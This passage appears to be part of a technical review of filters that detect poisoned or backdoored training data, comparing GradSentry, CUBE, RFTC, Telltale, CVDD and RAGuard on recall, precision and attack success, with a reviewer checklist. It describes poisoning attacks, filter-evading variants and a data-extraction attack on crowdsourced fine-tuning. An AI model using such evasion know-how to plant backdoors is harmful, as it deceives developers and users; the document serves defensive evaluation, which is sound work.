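The next table fills in the same rows for five filters, three of which (GradSentry, CUBE and RFTC) appeared in earlier sections. Telltale, from *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), trains a model on the suspect data, records each example's loss after every pass, and looks for a group of examples whose losses fluctuate differently late in training. CVDD learns what normal text looks like and flags the rest. It did best in the September 2026 test in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*.

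Each column describes one experiment, and some counts are worked back from the published percentages. A dash marks a blank.

| | GradSentry | CUBE | RFTC | Telltale | CVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Trivia questions | Trivia questions | Translation pairs | Small images | Mathematics questions |
| Poisons planted | 500 | 500 | – | 25 | 100 |
| Poison rate | 10% | 10% | 1% per trigger | 0.05% | 1.9% |
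| Recall | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 38.8% |
| Poisons missed | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 60 |
| False-positive rate | 0.04% | 33.8% | 0.0% | 0.61% | 1.3% |
| Clean examples removed | 2 | 1,521 | – | about 305 | 65 |
| Precision | 99.6% | 24.7% | over 99% | about 7% | 36.9% |
| Attack success without a filter | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 98.0% | 8.4% |
| Attack success after filtering | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
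| After matched random removal | – | – | – | – | – |
| After removing every poison | – | – | – | – | – |
| Task score without a filter | 63.3 | 63.3 | 52.4 | 93.1 | – |
| Task score after filtering | 62.4 | 61.2 | 52.2 | – | – |
| Margin of error on the task score | – | – | – | – | – |
| Scanning time | 145 seconds | 369 seconds | – | – | – |

None of the five has a random-removal control, a perfect-filter control or a margin of error. TraceGuard, discussed earlier, comes much closer to a complete report.

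### GradSentry and CUBE

GradSentry and CUBE both caught all 500 poisoned samples and cut attack success from 99.5% to zero. But CUBE also deleted a third of the clean data, while GradSentry deleted two clean examples.

The effect on accuracy was small. Across the four attacks Zhao and colleagues tried on this dataset, FreebaseQA, accuracy averaged 62.7% with no filter, 62.6% with GradSentry and 61.2% with CUBE. With 2,000 test questions, the margin of error for the difference between two single models is about three points. Training on the 4,500 clean examples alone would have shown more directly how CUBE's false alarms affected accuracy.

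GradSentry's own false-positive rate varied widely between datasets. The next table shows the running example recalculated with its rates under the same rare-word attack, with recall held at 100%.

| Dataset | False-positive rate | False alarms in the running example | Precision there |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 0.04% | about 440 | 36% |
| NQ | 0.56% | about 5,600 | 4.3% |
| WebQA | 8.9% | about 88,500 | 0.3% |

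These figures depend on the rates staying the same when poisons are much rarer, which is doubtful because GradSentry would probably have to use its default threshold.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked their own filter. They added ordinary sentences to each poisoned question and put part of the correct answer before the planted text, to make the gradients look more normal. GradSentry still caught every poisoned sample on all four datasets.

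### RFTC

A false-positive rate reported as "0.0%" could be anything below 0.05%. In the running example, that allows up to 500 false alarms. With RFTC's recall of 97.6%, precision could be anywhere from about 33% to 100%.

Chen and colleagues also ran RFTC on three datasets with no poisons, where it removed 4.74%, 0.04% and 9.42% of the examples. The 4.74% was on the translation dataset in the table, where RFTC's false-positive rate rounded to zero when poisons were present. The groups of answers that RFTC discards probably fill with clean examples when there are no poisons to fill them. At 4.74%, a developer with a million clean examples would lose 47,400.

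On the dataset of questions about short passages, where RFTC removed 9.42%, the model's score fell by 3.9 points. On the dataset where it removed 0.04%, the score rose by 1.0, which can't be due to the filter. In three other tests on that second dataset, RFTC caught at least 99.7% of the poisons with almost no false alarms, yet the retrained models scored between 46.4 and 48.6. Differences of a point or two between single training runs therefore mean little.

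Chen and colleagues report 203 billion operations per example, about a sixth as many as GraCeFul uses. Their count covers only GPU work and probably leaves out the clustering.

### Telltale

Gao, Peng and colleagues report that Telltale had a "detection accuracy" of at least 95.52% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.61% in all their evaluations. Detection accuracy, as they define it, is recall.

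Applied to the running example, these bounds give about 239 poisons and 6,100 clean examples flagged, a precision of just under 4%. This assumes that both rates hold at the lower poison rate. The researchers did test rates as low as 0.05%, and precision was already falling:

| Attack | Poison rate | Poisons caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, a slight warping of the image | 5% | 2,433 of 2,500 | 104 | 96% |
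| ISSBA, an invisible pattern | 1% | 486 of 500 | 113 | 81% |
| An attack designed to evade detection | 0.3% | 143 of 150 | about 980 | 13% |
| Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct | 0.05% | 24 of 25 | about 305 | 7% |
| Running example, at the stated bounds | 0.025% | 239 of 250 | about 6,100 | 4% |

Some results fall outside the stated bounds. Recall was 94.65% on a dataset of spoken digits, and the false-positive rate was 1.97% against the evasive attack, 0.75% on a large image dataset and 1.24% on clean images. At a rate of 1.24%, the filter would remove 12,400 examples from a clean dataset of a million. CT, a rival filter, had a false-positive rate of 6.59% on clean data, which Gao, Peng and colleagues call "low and negligible". At that rate, CT would remove 65,900 examples from a dataset of the same size.

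The researchers examined the 81 poisons that Telltale missed across the WaNet and ISSBA tests, rather than retraining a model on the filtered data. The backdoored model did not put 49 of these in the attacker's chosen class, and the researchers concluded that such poisons have no backdoor effect. The model did put the other 32 in that class, and without retraining nobody can tell whether the missed poisons could still create a backdoor.

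Telltale may also be hard to use for fine-tuning language models because it needs a long record of losses. Most of these tests trained a model for 50 to 400 passes over the data, while Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned for three passes and Chen and colleagues for one. Telltale did work on two text datasets, but with small classifiers trained for 50 and 100 passes.

### A test on crowdsourced data

The attacker in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* wants a model to reveal questions that other people contributed to its training data. Each poisoned sample pairs a request for a question on some topic, such as matrices, with a suitable question. These samples contain no strange trigger or harmful answer for a filter to detect.

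With 100 poisons, the attacker recovered 8.4% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word from one model, compared with 2.4% from the same model trained without poisons. These are the attack figures behind the CVDD column.

The researchers tried three anomaly detectors, each on the questions, the answers and both together, as well as a language-model judge. They write that most of the ten configurations detected nothing, but their results show zero recall for only five. Another two caught at most 4% of the poisons. CVDD did best when it read only the answers, but still missed about 60 poisons. In another experiment on the same model, 50 poisons raised the recovery rate to 8.8%, so the attack would probably have survived the best filter.

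The researchers also gave the detectors an advantage by setting each one to flag 2% of the data, close to the true poison rate, which a developer wouldn't know.

A detector's precision can depend heavily on whether duplicates are counted. When given only the questions, a detector called DATE had a recall of 40% and a precision of 2%. The researchers had removed duplicate texts first, and these figures would fit DATE flagging about 100 texts, including two of only five distinct poisoned requests. If each poisoned request appeared 20 times in the training data, deleting every copy of those two would remove 40 poisons along with about 100 clean examples, a precision of nearly 30%.

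### A test on preference data

The closest example for preference data comes from image generators. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned pairs of images in which one is marked as better. The preferred image looks harmless and fits its prompt, but a model's representation of it resembles that of an unwanted concept. The attack succeeded up to 96.9% of the time, depending on the goal.

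Two detectors based on reward scores, which estimate how much people would like an image, had AUROCs of 0.657 and 0.670. With thresholds set on separate clean pairs to give a 5% false-positive rate, they caught at most 8.6% of the poisons. In the running example, a filter with those rates would remove about 22 poisons and 50,000 clean examples, a precision of 0.04%, and leave about 228 poisons. Results might differ for language-model preference data, because these poisons exploit how models represent images.

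### A survey of 21 evaluations

Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of filters for retrieved documents and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the filter used. Without that rate, readers can't calculate precision at any poison rate. The 12 seem to include one evaluation that gave a partial figure and another that gave only its target rate. Only one of the 21 reported a ranking measure such as AUROC.

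The survey also found that many of the poisons were easy to recognise. In at least eight evaluations, the poisoned documents contained the user's question word for word. In five others, they had a different giveaway, such as repeated text or unusual length. In one, the poisons were mostly 119 to 162 words long and every clean document had 100, so counting words gave an AUROC of 0.999.

Kumar and Sahaym tested how much a giveaway can matter by deleting only the copied question from the poisons in PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack. The retrieval system still found 93% of the poisons, but RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. The share of poisons RAGuard missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, with a false-positive rate of about 6% both times.

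### A checklist for reviewers

- Find the recall and false-positive rate at one threshold. If the paper gives recall and F1 instead, work back to the number of false alarms.
- Check how the researchers chose the threshold, and whether they used the test labels or the true poison rate.
- Recalculate precision at a realistic poison rate. Treat "0.0%" as anything up to 0.05%, and check whether the filter's rates are likely to hold when poisons are rarer.
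- Look for a test on clean data. If there isn't one, don't assume that the filter leaves clean datasets alone.
- Look for attack success after retraining, and compare it with no filter, matched random removal and removal of every poison.
- Check that the change in task performance has a margin of error, and find out which kinds of clean example the filter removed.
- Compare the abstract with the worst result in the paper, including any attack designed to evade the filter.
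- See whether a trivial rule, such as document length or one repeated phrase, would find the same poisons.
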